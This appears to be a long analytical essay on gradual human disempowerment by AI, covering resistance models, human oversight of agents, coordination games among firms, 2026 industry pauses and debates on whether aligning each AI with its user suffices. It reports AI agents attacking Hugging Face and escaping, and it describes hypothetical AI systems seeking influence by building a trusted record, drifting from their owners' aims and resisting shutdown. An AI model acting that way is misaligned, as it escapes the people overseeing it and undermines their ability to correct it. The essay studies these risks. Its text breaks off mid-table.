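Both accounts describe gradual change, but people lose in different ways. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the factory suffers a series of cyberattacks and fraudulent orders, its staff stop trusting one another, and it goes out of business when a supplier fails. In the account by Kulveit and co-authors, the factory may thrive and make better steel at lower prices while people no longer have any say in it, so someone looking only for damage would notice the problem in Kasirzadeh's scenario but not this one.

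The accounts also differ in tractability. If the danger comes from accumulating harms, reducing any one of them makes a collapse less likely, even if the others continue. Each bank that gets better at stopping AI fraud helps a little. If the danger is that people become unnecessary, preventing fraud helps much less, and might even make it easier to hand over more decisions to AI.

### Do these accounts leave out resistance?

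Jedlička says neither account sufficiently explains social mechanisms, the recurring ways in which people and institutions respond to a new technology. He argues that their feedback loops only make things worse. Nobody in either account resists effectively, although many people in history have. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI.

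Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union has stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government controls its companies more tightly. People who expect AI to take over may also organise to stop it before it can. He calls a large enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity".

The charge is partly unfair. Kulveit and co-authors ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They also discuss at some length how markets, states and culture might check one another, and conclude that these checks would probably fail. But they describe the direction of each effect without estimating its size, so a reader can't tell whether the forces that reduce human influence would outweigh the ones that restore it.

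A simple model shows what the disagreement turns on. Let h be the share of important decisions that people effectively control. Each year AI takes over a fraction a of that share, and people win back a fraction b of what they have lost:

$$\text{change in } h = -a\,h + b\,(1-h)$$

The share of decisions people control settles at h = b/(a + b). If AI takes over 10% of the decisions people control each year (a), and people win back 5% of those AI controls (b), people end up controlling a third of all decisions. They never lose everything, because the number of decisions they win back each year grows as AI's share grows.

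Now suppose that people can only win back control by using the influence they still have:

$$\text{change in } h = -a\,h + b\,h\,(1-h)$$

If b is larger than a, h settles at 1 − a/b. Otherwise it falls to zero. With the same figures of 10% for a and 5% for b, people now lose everything, and they would need b to be 15% to keep a third. Small differences in how hard people push back can determine whether the loss is partial or total.

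The main question is whether resistance relies on the kind of power that AI takes away. Jedlička's best examples suggest that it often does. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed scripts and couldn't get good ones from AI. If they could have, they could have waited the strike out. The textile workers had less leverage, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

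Votes, lawsuits and public anger don't depend on labour as directly, and they may be enough in some countries. National differences help only if a country can keep people in charge when its rivals don't, and that depends on the payoffs of the competition between them. China is also an awkward example of resistance, because its ruling party could keep control over AI while most citizens lost what influence they had.

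Jedlička's criticism is more damaging to Kasirzadeh's scenario than to the other one, because victims of fraud, surveillance and job loss know they have been harmed and tend to complain. People who are getting richer while their opinions matter less have no obvious point at which to start protesting.

He doesn't claim to have refuted either account. He thinks disempowerment is still possible, that a failed revolt could entrench it, and that events might follow the gradual story for years before unrest interrupts them. He also doesn't specify when each of his mechanisms would prevail, so his own account has the same gap. But if resistance can change the outcome, campaigners, unions and lawmakers have something to work on, and the process is less inevitable than the six claims can make it sound.

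### What better design can repair

People often fail to check AI agents' work because they are asked to check the wrong things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that nobody can approve every action in a long chain, and recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. The purchasing manager might approve every new supplier and every order above a certain size, and ignore the rest. The report also recommends relaxing these requirements once an agent has shown that it is reliable. This is a sensible way to handle honest mistakes, but it is dangerous if the agent is seeking influence, because such an agent would also build up a good record.

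Another option is to require the overseer to give reasons. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having her record her own choice before she sees the agent's, so that she can't simply agree with it. She might also have to answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind. This should help when she makes a few important decisions a day, but with 200 orders a day she would soon paste in the same sentence each time or ask an AI system to write it. Showing her the agent's explanation may not help either. According to Spatola, a Stanford analysis found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task and people have a reason to check.

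Measuring oversight directly may be the most useful fix. The factory could slip ten bad orders a month into the manager's queue and count how many she stops. Anthropic's study did essentially this to its testers, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it as a regular check on overseers, with a break or retraining for those who miss too many. They warn that such checks are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game them, as they do other measures.

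Firms will adopt some of these repairs without a law because they benefit from them. They don't want agents to delete their databases, and managers don't want to click a button 200 times a day, so a design that requires fewer approvals and catches more mistakes will spread. Auto mode is already spreading this way. On 22 October Anthropic said that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, although the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

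Repairs that cost time are more vulnerable. Suppose AI multiplies a worker's output by k, and a firm has everyone work without it one day in five to keep their skills. The firm then loses this share of its output:

$$\text{loss} = 0.2 \times \frac{k-1}{k}$$

Keeping people in practice reduces output by about 7% if AI raises output by half, 10% if AI doubles it, and 18% if AI multiplies it by ten. The loss therefore grows as AI improves, which is also when people forget fastest. A hammer factory with a 5% profit margin couldn't afford even the 7% loss unless its rivals also kept their workers in practice.

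Competition isn't always the cause, though. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month. Restoring the old share of commented reviews would have taken about six a month each if everyone's workload had grown in proportion, which seems manageable. The company's target counted merged pull requests but did not measure how well anyone had read them, so its managers could have fixed part of the problem by choosing a better target. The fix gets harder as the volume of code grows. If the volume tripled again with the same reviewers, each would need to comment on about 17 pull requests a month.

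Airlines compete fiercely on price but still pay to keep their pilots in practice. Regulators require recurrent training from every carrier, so no airline gains by dropping it, and a crash is impossible to hide. In the manager's industry, no rule requires her competitors to keep people who know how to choose steel, and nobody investigates a bad batch the way they investigate a plane crash.

Lawmakers have mostly required human review, which is easier than showing that the review works. Spatola notes that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are developing rules for government use of AI that include human review, and he worries that officials will confuse having a person in the process with having that person's judgement. An agency could satisfy a rule that a person must approve each decision even if its reviewers noticed only one dangerous command in seven. A rule that the agency must publish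 how many planted errors its reviewers catch would be harder to satisfy.

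## Coordination among few actors and among many

If a law made every factory keep managers who can judge steel, none of them would lose customers by doing so. Without that law, the factories have a coordination problem, and how hard it is to solve depends a lot on how many there are.

### A game between ten firms

Suppose ten firms each decide whether to drop human review of what their AI systems do. Dropping review saves a firm $3 million a year, but its unreviewed mistakes cost every firm, itself included, $1 million a year, because bad parts and fraudulent orders spread through a supply chain that all ten share. Each firm therefore gains $2 million a year by dropping review, whatever the other nine do. But if all ten drop it, each saves $3 million and loses $10 million, which leaves it $7 million a year worse off than if all had kept it.

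Game theorists call this a many-player prisoner's dilemma. They reserve "coordination game" for cases such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, where nobody gains by doing something different from everyone else. Writers on AI often call both coordination problems, although the two have different solutions.

Now suppose some firms sign a binding agreement to keep review, and everybody else drops it:

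| Firms in the agreement | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −7 |
| 3 | −7 | −4 |
| 4 | −6 | −3 |
| 7 | −3 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | – |

Members of the agreement do better than they would with no agreement only if there are at least four of them, when each gets −6 instead of −7. But an outsider always gets 3 more than a member, so every firm would rather stay out and let the others sign. If a firm leaves a four-member agreement and the other three carry on, its payoff rises from −6 to −4. Members can discourage this with a clause that ends the agreement when membership falls below a set number. If the minimum is four, a firm that left would get −7, so it stays. A minimum of ten would get everyone to 0, but then any one firm could block the agreement.

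A government could instead charge firms for dropping review. Any charge above 2 exceeds what a firm gains by dropping review, so all ten would keep it and none would pay.

Without a charge, outsiders also gain market share. Suppose the ten firms start the same size, and lower costs let the six outsiders' sales grow 10% a year faster than the four members'. The members' share of the market falls from 40% to 29% after five years and 20% after ten. If the harm depends on how much of the market runs without review, it rises from 6 to just over 7 within five years. From then on the members would have been better off if nobody had signed, even though nobody has broken the agreement.

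The problem is harder to solve with more firms. Suppose there are 10,000, and each one that drops review saves 3 and costs every firm 0.001. If they all drop it, each ends at −7, as before, but an agreement to keep review now needs at least 3,001 members to leave them better off. A coordination problem is diffuse when the harm comes from so many parties, each adding so little, that no group small enough to negotiate could prevent it. A charge of 3 would still work, but someone would have to find out which of the 10,000 firms had dropped review.

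### When people have solved such problems

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups often provide things that benefit all their members, because each member gets a noticeable share of the benefit. Large groups, he argued, usually have to reward or punish members individually to get them to contribute. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and fisheries for centuries without ruining them. The Swiss village of Törbel adopted a rule in 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily count the cows, and the official who collected the fines kept half of them.

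Research on cooperation suggests that it is easier when there are few parties and they expect to keep dealing with one another, can check who is complying, and can punish anyone who isn't. Later cases suggest that a cheap alternative to the harmful behaviour also helps.

The ten-firm game shows why repetition helps. Suppose all ten keep review until somebody drops it, and then all of them drop it forever. A firm that cheats gains 2 in the first year and loses 7 in every later year. If it values each year at a fraction w of the year before, honesty pays when

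$$2 < \frac{7w}{1-w}, \quad \text{or} \quad w > \frac{2}{9} \approx 0.22$$

So firms need to care only a little about the future, provided their rivals notice cheating quickly. A firm with w = 0.7 would cheat if it expected to hide the cheating for five years, but not if it expected to hide it for four.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 met nearly all of these conditions. Governments wanted to phase out CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and aerosols, because the gases destroy the ozone layer. Only a few companies made most of them, and DuPont, the largest, was already working on substitutes. The treaty took effect only once at least 11 countries that together used two thirds of the world's supply had ratified it. Members stopped trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, which removed most of the advantage of staying out, and richer members later paid the costs of poorer ones. In 2018 scientists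 who monitored the atmosphere found that emissions of one CFC were rising, although governments reported almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell after Chinese officials cracked down.

Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the world now makes almost no CFCs. But phasing out CFCs was an easier problem than the ten-firm game. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country did it, so the country with the largest producer had little temptation to cheat.

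Antibiotic resistance fails most of the conditions. A course of antibiotics usually helps the patient and makes the drugs slightly less effective for everyone else. Millions of doctors, patients and farmers make these choices, and often nobody can tell which prescriptions were unnecessary. Governments made joint declarations at the United Nations in 2016 and 2024, but no country faces a penalty for ignoring them. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (Murray et al., 2022) attributed 1.27 million deaths in 2019 to drug-resistant bacteria.

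People have still made some progress in reducing antibiotic use. In 2014 England's chief medical officer wrote to the family practices that prescribed the most antibiotics, telling them that 80% of practices in their area prescribed fewer. Over the next six months they prescribed about 3% less than similar practices that got no letter. Dutch farmers cut antibiotic use by roughly 70% in the decade after 2009, when their government set targets and made farms record what they used. Every avoided prescription helps a little, whereas a pact like the hammer makers' achieves nothing until enough makers sign.

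The number of parties can be a misleading guide to how hard coordination is. CFCs had hundreds of millions of users, but governments only had to regulate the producers. Antibiotics also have few producers, but nobody wants to shut them down, because most of their products do a lot of good. Controlling a product at its source works well when the goal is to eliminate it, and much less well when the goal is to have it used more carefully.

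### Could a handful of people agree to slow down?

Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that limiting dangerous AI is as hard as people assume. She notes that four of the people supposedly trapped in an arms race, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, all say that AI poses a huge risk. She questions whether, if they decided together to pause, they would really fail to win over the others they needed or to work out how to verify the pause. China's leader would also have to agree, but she sees no reason to think he would ignore incentives or want AI regardless of the danger to his own country.

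Her post is short and consists mostly of questions, so it doesn't show that an agreement is easy. But it gives readers reason to ask anyone who calls an agreement impossible which step would fail.

The answer may depend on how dangerous the leaders think AI is. In the ten-firm game, each firm that drops review adds to the harm. Suppose instead that one reckless project creates a probability p of a disaster in which everyone loses 10, and that further reckless projects don't raise p. If everyone is being careful, the first firm to become reckless expects a payoff of 3 − 10p instead of 0. If p is above 30%, no firm wants to go first, and the firms only need to trust one another. If p is below 30%, some firm will be tempted, and the firms need penalties as well. Either way, a firm that expects another to be reckless does better by being reckless too, since the danger will exist anyway.

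If the four leaders privately believe that a race would probably end in disaster, Grace's puzzle is real, because none of them gains by cheating. But they may instead believe that their own projects are safe enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, although never zero. A leader who believes this about his own company but not its rivals has a reason to stay ahead. Better evidence about the danger could therefore do more for cooperation than another appeal, at least if it persuaded those who think they are the careful ones.

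Some critics of the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper argue that coordination would be feasible in the period when AI does most of the work. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people would need to agree. These people will deal with one another repeatedly, which makes stable cooperation possible, and governments can regulate the companies. Truthful AI advisers could also warn them where competition was leading. The critics don't see why people in such a strong position would compete so hard that they lost control of their own future.

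Repetition deters only if rivals will still be able to retaliate. A company that expected a few months' lead in self-improving AI to become permanent would have little reason to fear later retaliation, so its w could easily be below 0.22. The number of parties may also not stay small for long. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year and that the number of people building it was growing rapidly. They thought stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

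### Development and deployment

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that even if people could agree to restrain the development of AI, restraining its use would be much harder. Only a few companies develop the most capable systems, but every firm, ministry and individual can use them, and each has rivals who will use them. He expects rules requiring human oversight to be expensive and difficult to enforce, and to face pressure from countries without them. An AI system could get around such rules by paying somebody to sign whatever it decides. A reviewer who argues with the AI slows everything down, and her employer is likely to replace her.

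His argument is strongest for competitive delegation. The hammer factory's problem involves thousands of purchasing managers. An inspector can see that a manager approved an order, but not whether she thought about it. Nobody has a quick alternative either, because careful review takes time that rivals would save by skipping it.

One reply is that governments could limit AI use through developers, since firms can't deploy models that haven't been built. Governments reduced CFC use by regulating producers, and a limit on the most capable models would similarly limit what firms could delegate. That would probably slow delegation, but it wouldn't reverse it. Programmers already approve almost everything their agents ask to do, and a purchasing manager could stop reading the orders that today's agents place. As with antibiotics, people mostly want to keep the product and use it better, and developers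 can't make their customers pay attention.

Influence-seeking arises in training, so it involves the fewest actors, at least for now, while delegation involves the most. Proxy failures also occur in many places, but most of them aren't coordination problems. A city can replace its count of reported crimes with a better measure on its own, because it doesn't lose anything to other cities by doing so. Sellers who train AI to win over customers are an exception, since honesty can cost them sales.

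### What AI companies did under pressure

The companies that build the most capable models would be the easiest parties to coordinate, and in 2026 several of them tried. In February, according to Transformer, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its new policy was to pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had been the company most willing to bind itself, but this is how a firm in the ten-firm game would behave.

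By June Anthropic was offering to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter hostile to the company, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals would always refuse. That is probably too harsh, because a conditional promise, though easy to make, lets rivals know that they wouldn't be exploited if they joined. According to Fudan University's summary of one such proposal, the condition is there because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. The proposal also required the companies to be able to verify one another's pauses.

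In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge means that everybody knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It can be enough to start cooperation when nobody wants to be the first to defect, but in the ten-firm game every firm could have this common knowledge and still drop review.

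After its agents attacked Hugging Face and another agent escaped in September, OpenAI unilaterally paused training of its most advanced models. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI says that the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether its rivals keep to comparable standards.

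These pauses are evidence that companies don't always race, but not that they will make sacrifices for the common good. OpenAI's agents had broken into its own research systems, among others, and another escape could have brought lawsuits and lost customers. A firm that suffers most of the harm from its own recklessness will stop even if nobody else does. A pause before anything had gone wrong would be better evidence of restraint.

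Also in September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which matters for the others because a company can't safely slow down unless it can check that its rivals are doing the same. Amodei warned that some forms of industry coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back a product because cartels usually harm customers this way.

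*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. This supports Grace's suspicion that getting the relevant people to talk isn't the hard part. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan 2026) describes the obstacles as domestic and foreign competition, the companies' desire for profit, and opposition from President Trump. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to go public, and OpenAI had put off its own offering for the year while it worked on safety.

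On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Because the accord has no penalty, firms have as much incentive to cheat as before, although auditors could eventually make cheating easier to detect. The accord also covers how carefully companies build AI, not how fast.

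### Since October

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic was also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it more interesting evidence than OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones.

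Outsiders can't confirm much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches believes that something was moved. It also notes that products kept arriving, including two new models ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research has continued during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time.

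Google didn't slow down with Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's plan and not a strong source, counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Amodei as saying that leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, slowing down for six weeks is a real sacrifice, and companies that don't slow down gain some of what Anthropic loses.

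Anthropic might gain recruits in return. Amodei argues that a company can start a "race to the top" by adopting a good practice that attracts employees who care about it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This hiring advantage would reduce the gain from dropping safeguards, and so the size of the charge a government would need to impose. But it works only for practices that recruits can see and care about. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that a company trying to stay in front also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

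He also thinks the promise of embedded evaluators, which OpenAI matched, "has not entirely survived contact with reality". The companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. This is a problem for Grace's optimism about verification, because evaluators need to see how a company trains its models, which is also what its competitors would most like to know.

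Amodei now wants legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he thinks self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. His proposals include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to develop its successors. The law would apply to every leading US company, so none would fall behind another by obeying it, just as none would under a charge in the ten-firm game. It would not cover Chinese companies. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as putting the US lead at no more than six to twelve months, so a few such waits would not use it up, but an endless series might. He still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

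OpenAI answered within hours by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The proposal's named authors include Altman and Brockman, who wrote in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take global surveillance. They still want to build smarter AI, but they now think some limit is worth seeking.

The accord now has some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January, and committees of their boards aim to meet by then to review compliance. Nobody yet knows whether the companies will meet these deadlines, or what would happen to one that didn't.

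Progress between the United States and China has been slower. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. By mid-November a mechanism for warning each other of serious incidents was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). After the two leaders met again that month, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to KDLG's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

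The most specific result of that meeting concerned delegation. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two leaders agreed that a person should be involved in launching any major military operation. The agreement has only two parties, who will go on dealing with each other for decades, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement. The article also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, who says that China's army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies, and that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. A general who approved an AI system's list of targets in ten seconds would satisfy the agreement as Bessent describes it, and neither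 country can find out how long the other's generals take.

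## Whether aligning each AI with its user would be enough

A general's approval of an AI system's targets in ten seconds is most dangerous when the system is pursuing something his army doesn't want. If the system reliably did what the army wanted, it could warn the army's leaders that the race for speed was about to kill them, and help them look for a way to escape it. A hammer factory owner whose AI worked for her could likewise ask it how to avoid losing control of her business.

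Researchers use the term single-single alignment for one AI system reliably doing what one user or organisation wants. Much of the tractability question depends on whether this would be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Alignment mainly involves a handful of developers, while competitive delegation involves thousands of firms. If single-single alignment would also prevent gradual disempowerment, a diffuse social problem reduces to a technical one, and additional researchers can work on alignment without also having to address how firms delegate to AI. If it wouldn't, the number of alignment researchers could double and people might be just as likely to lose their influence.

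### The strategy-stealing assumption

The main argument that aligning each AI with its user would be enough is called the strategy-stealing argument, after a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. If she had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use her strategy himself, and both would win, which is impossible.

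*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies a similar idea to influence over the future. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. People could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence, each should do about as well as the AI, and people should end up with about 99% of the influence.

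This assumes that people can always use aligned AI to copy how an unaligned AI gains influence. That isn't obvious, because the unaligned AI already knows what it wants, while people need influence they can use for goals they haven't chosen yet. But it is plausible for most ways of getting rich. If an unaligned AI makes a fortune by designing better batteries, an aligned AI can design them too and pay the profits to its owner.

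The argument fails if people can't build aligned AI that is as capable as unaligned AI, because they then couldn't copy the unaligned AI's strategies. It can also fail because people are physically vulnerable in ways that AI isn't. An AI could threaten to release a deadly disease, and people couldn't make the same threat in return because AI doesn't get ill.

Christiano also worries that people care about many things besides the long-term future. Suppose the AI spends all of its 1% on gaining future influence, while people spend only a tenth of their 99%. People are investing 9.9% against the AI's 1%, so the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano considers this a one-time loss and says the majority might win some of it back, for example by taxing savers.

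Whether people lose only once depends on how much of their returns they reinvest. They could set aside a tenth of their wealth and reinvest everything it earns, or keep all their wealth invested but spend 90% of the income each year.

| Growth in the AI's resources | AI's share if people set aside a tenth once | AI's share if people reinvest a tenth of their income |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 9% | 1% |
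| 100-fold | 9% | 39% |
| 1,000-fold | 9% | 84% |

People who spend most of their income start out far ahead but eventually lose nearly everything, even though their AI is perfectly aligned and does exactly what they ask.

Wei Dai, who has long written about AI alignment, raised a different problem in the discussion of Christiano's post. He argued that an AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't make them, and that a user can't copy a strategy she doesn't understand. Christiano replied that the user wouldn't give narrow orders such as "start a car company". She would ask the AI to make her money and keep her in control of the company and its profits, and the AI would work out what she would want if she thought carefully about it.

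Dai then asked what would happen if the owner tried to switch the AI off and it believed, perhaps wrongly, that on reflection she would want it to keep running. Christiano answered that "staying in control" must also be interpreted as she would interpret it on reflection. I don't think this fully removes the difficulty. The owner can easily check whether an AI follows her orders, but an AI that only follows orders may lose to its rivals. An AI that does what she would want on reflection can compete, but she has to trust its account of what that is.

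### Companies that nobody steers

Andrew Critch made the best-known case against relying on single-single alignment, or aligning each AI with its user, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021). He tells stories in which humanity dies out without any one person or machine being responsible.

In the main story, software companies sell an AI assistant that advises managers and turns out to be able to do nearly all of their job. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated ones trade with one another faster than people can follow, and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. These companies sell people wonderful things at very low prices, so nobody can prove in court that they are doing harm. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them happy. By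 the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them, and the companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with loose rules boom until stricter countries relax theirs. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. People may swap places at the front, and somebody who wanders off will usually catch up, so persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to leave it.

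In this analogy, aligning one company's AI might be like persuading one walker. Critch thinks that giving each AI a strong preference for human survival is valuable, but that people also need to reduce competitive pressure and find ways for companies to cooperate.

Christiano didn't see how this could happen if the AI systems were aligned. He thought an aligned company would also automate, trade quickly and produce as much as it could, but would then hand the proceeds to its shareholders. He asked what would stop it from doing so, and why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

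Critch replied that the board would have told its AI chief executive not to check in. At first the AI checks in regularly. The board then finds that these meetings slow the company down, so it tells the AI to act without them, even after the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wants the others to stop doing this, but they fail to negotiate an agreement.

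Christiano considers a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants a central example of misalignment, so part of the disagreement is about words. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If each decision preserved 99.99% of the board's intentions, only about 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions. But this calculation holds only if errors accumulate uncorrected, and Christiano expects an aligned system to help its owners catch them.

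The other part of the disagreement is about how much it costs to keep serving people. Christiano thinks it costs very little. He estimates that if he saved 95% of his income while everyone else saved 99%, his share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. With simple compounding, the loss is about 31%. Nobody needs 5% of an economy that large to live well, and governments routinely use taxes to move far more than that from high savers to low savers.

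Critch replied that groups who want only to maximise production might cooperate better with one another than groups with complicated human values, and so gradually win. Christiano asked for an example. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its best ideas to Chinese manufacturers would do worse than one that sold them, so he didn't see why competition would favour the generous one. Critch never gave him a convincing case, and I think Christiano had the better argument. Critch's stronger point is that companies will deploy AI once it is reliable enough to give them an advantage, which may be well before it is reliable enough to keep people in control. Some programmers approve 97% of their agent's requests, which suggests that the threshold for deployment may be low.

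Critch and Christiano also disagreed about what a new researcher should work on. Critch argued that technology companies already have a financial incentive worth trillions of dollars to make AI do what they want, so a newcomer could achieve more by studying how AI-run companies and countries might bargain and cooperate. He didn't want people already working on alignment to switch. Christiano pointed out that the companies in the story try to align their AI and fail, which he saw as a reason to help them. Carl Shulman added that aligned AI systems could do the research on cooperation once they were capable enough, and that the most important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI.

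One commenter described how a war could start without misalignment in the ordinary sense. Two countries hand military decisions to AI systems that are honest and loyal but bad at bargaining. The systems make threats in good faith, convince their governments that the threats are wise, and end up in a war that moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that governments would delegate so completely to a system that couldn't foresee this. His objection makes the scenario less likely, but an AI whose goals exactly match its user's can still give bad advice.

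### Would people ask, and would they listen?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research revived the argument when the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper came out in early 2025. He doubted that the failures it describes could happen if developers solved single-single alignment with a small alignment tax (the extra cost or lost performance of using an aligned AI instead of an unaligned one). One of the paper's co-authors agreed that this was an obvious objection and that the paper hadn't answered it directly.

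Greenblatt cares about who gets to spend the profits, and he doesn't mind if people hand every decision to AI. The owner of the hammer factory could let an aligned AI run the whole business, and it would still be hers. She, or the board of a larger company, could also ask the AI what would happen under any proposed way of running the firm. If the AI predicted that people would lose control, they would choose something else. Shareholders, directors and ministers all have selfish reasons to keep their power, so they wouldn't need to be noble or coordinate with rivals to do this. Some organisations might still go wrong, but the others could use courts to contain them.

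Kulveit asked who the "we" doing the asking would be. In his view, chief executives and prime ministers have much less freedom than Greenblatt assumes. They get power, status and money, and in return they mostly do what helps their institution survive and grow. AI systems aligned to such institutions would serve goals that no individual holds. He also doubted that today's AI is aligned to individual users, or that any developer seriously aims for that. If somebody asked a well-behaved AI how to escape gradual disempowerment, it might reply that the government needed massive reform, say that it couldn't legally help, and offer mental health advice instead.

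Greenblatt thought that people in power would be too savvy to put an AI in charge of their organisation and align it to a mission statement instead of to themselves. He expected some of them to mislead everyone else about what was happening, perhaps by controlling who could get honest AI advice. He found it much harder to believe that their own organisations would fool them before they had asked for any advice.

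#### A one-time cost or a permanent one

A defender of the paper proposed a contest to show what Greenblatt was missing. Two teams of people and AI compete for a week, and the more powerful team survives. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that people must stay in charge. The defender expected the first team to win and its people to lose control.

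Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive. If alignment is solved, the second team's AI can pursue power in the same ways and let people decide in the end how to use that power. The AI would have to spend a little to keep them alive, but feeding everybody costs only about 1% of the world's output today and would cost an even smaller share in a richer world.

He also worked out what happens if alignment isn't solved. Suppose the careful team's lead over the reckless one is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead, and the winner takes everything. If being careful doesn't slow the team down, it wins half the time. If it has to stop for a month to work on alignment, it wins only when it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. If the month's work succeeds half the time, the chance of a good outcome is 1/6, a third of what it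 would be without the delay. That is a large reduction, but the team has to stop only once.

Greenblatt thought the main disagreement was whether the tax is permanent. Suppose two companies start out equal, and one of them pays for alignment.

| Time since the start | Share after losing 10% of its resources once | Share if it falls 5% further behind each month |
|---|---|---|
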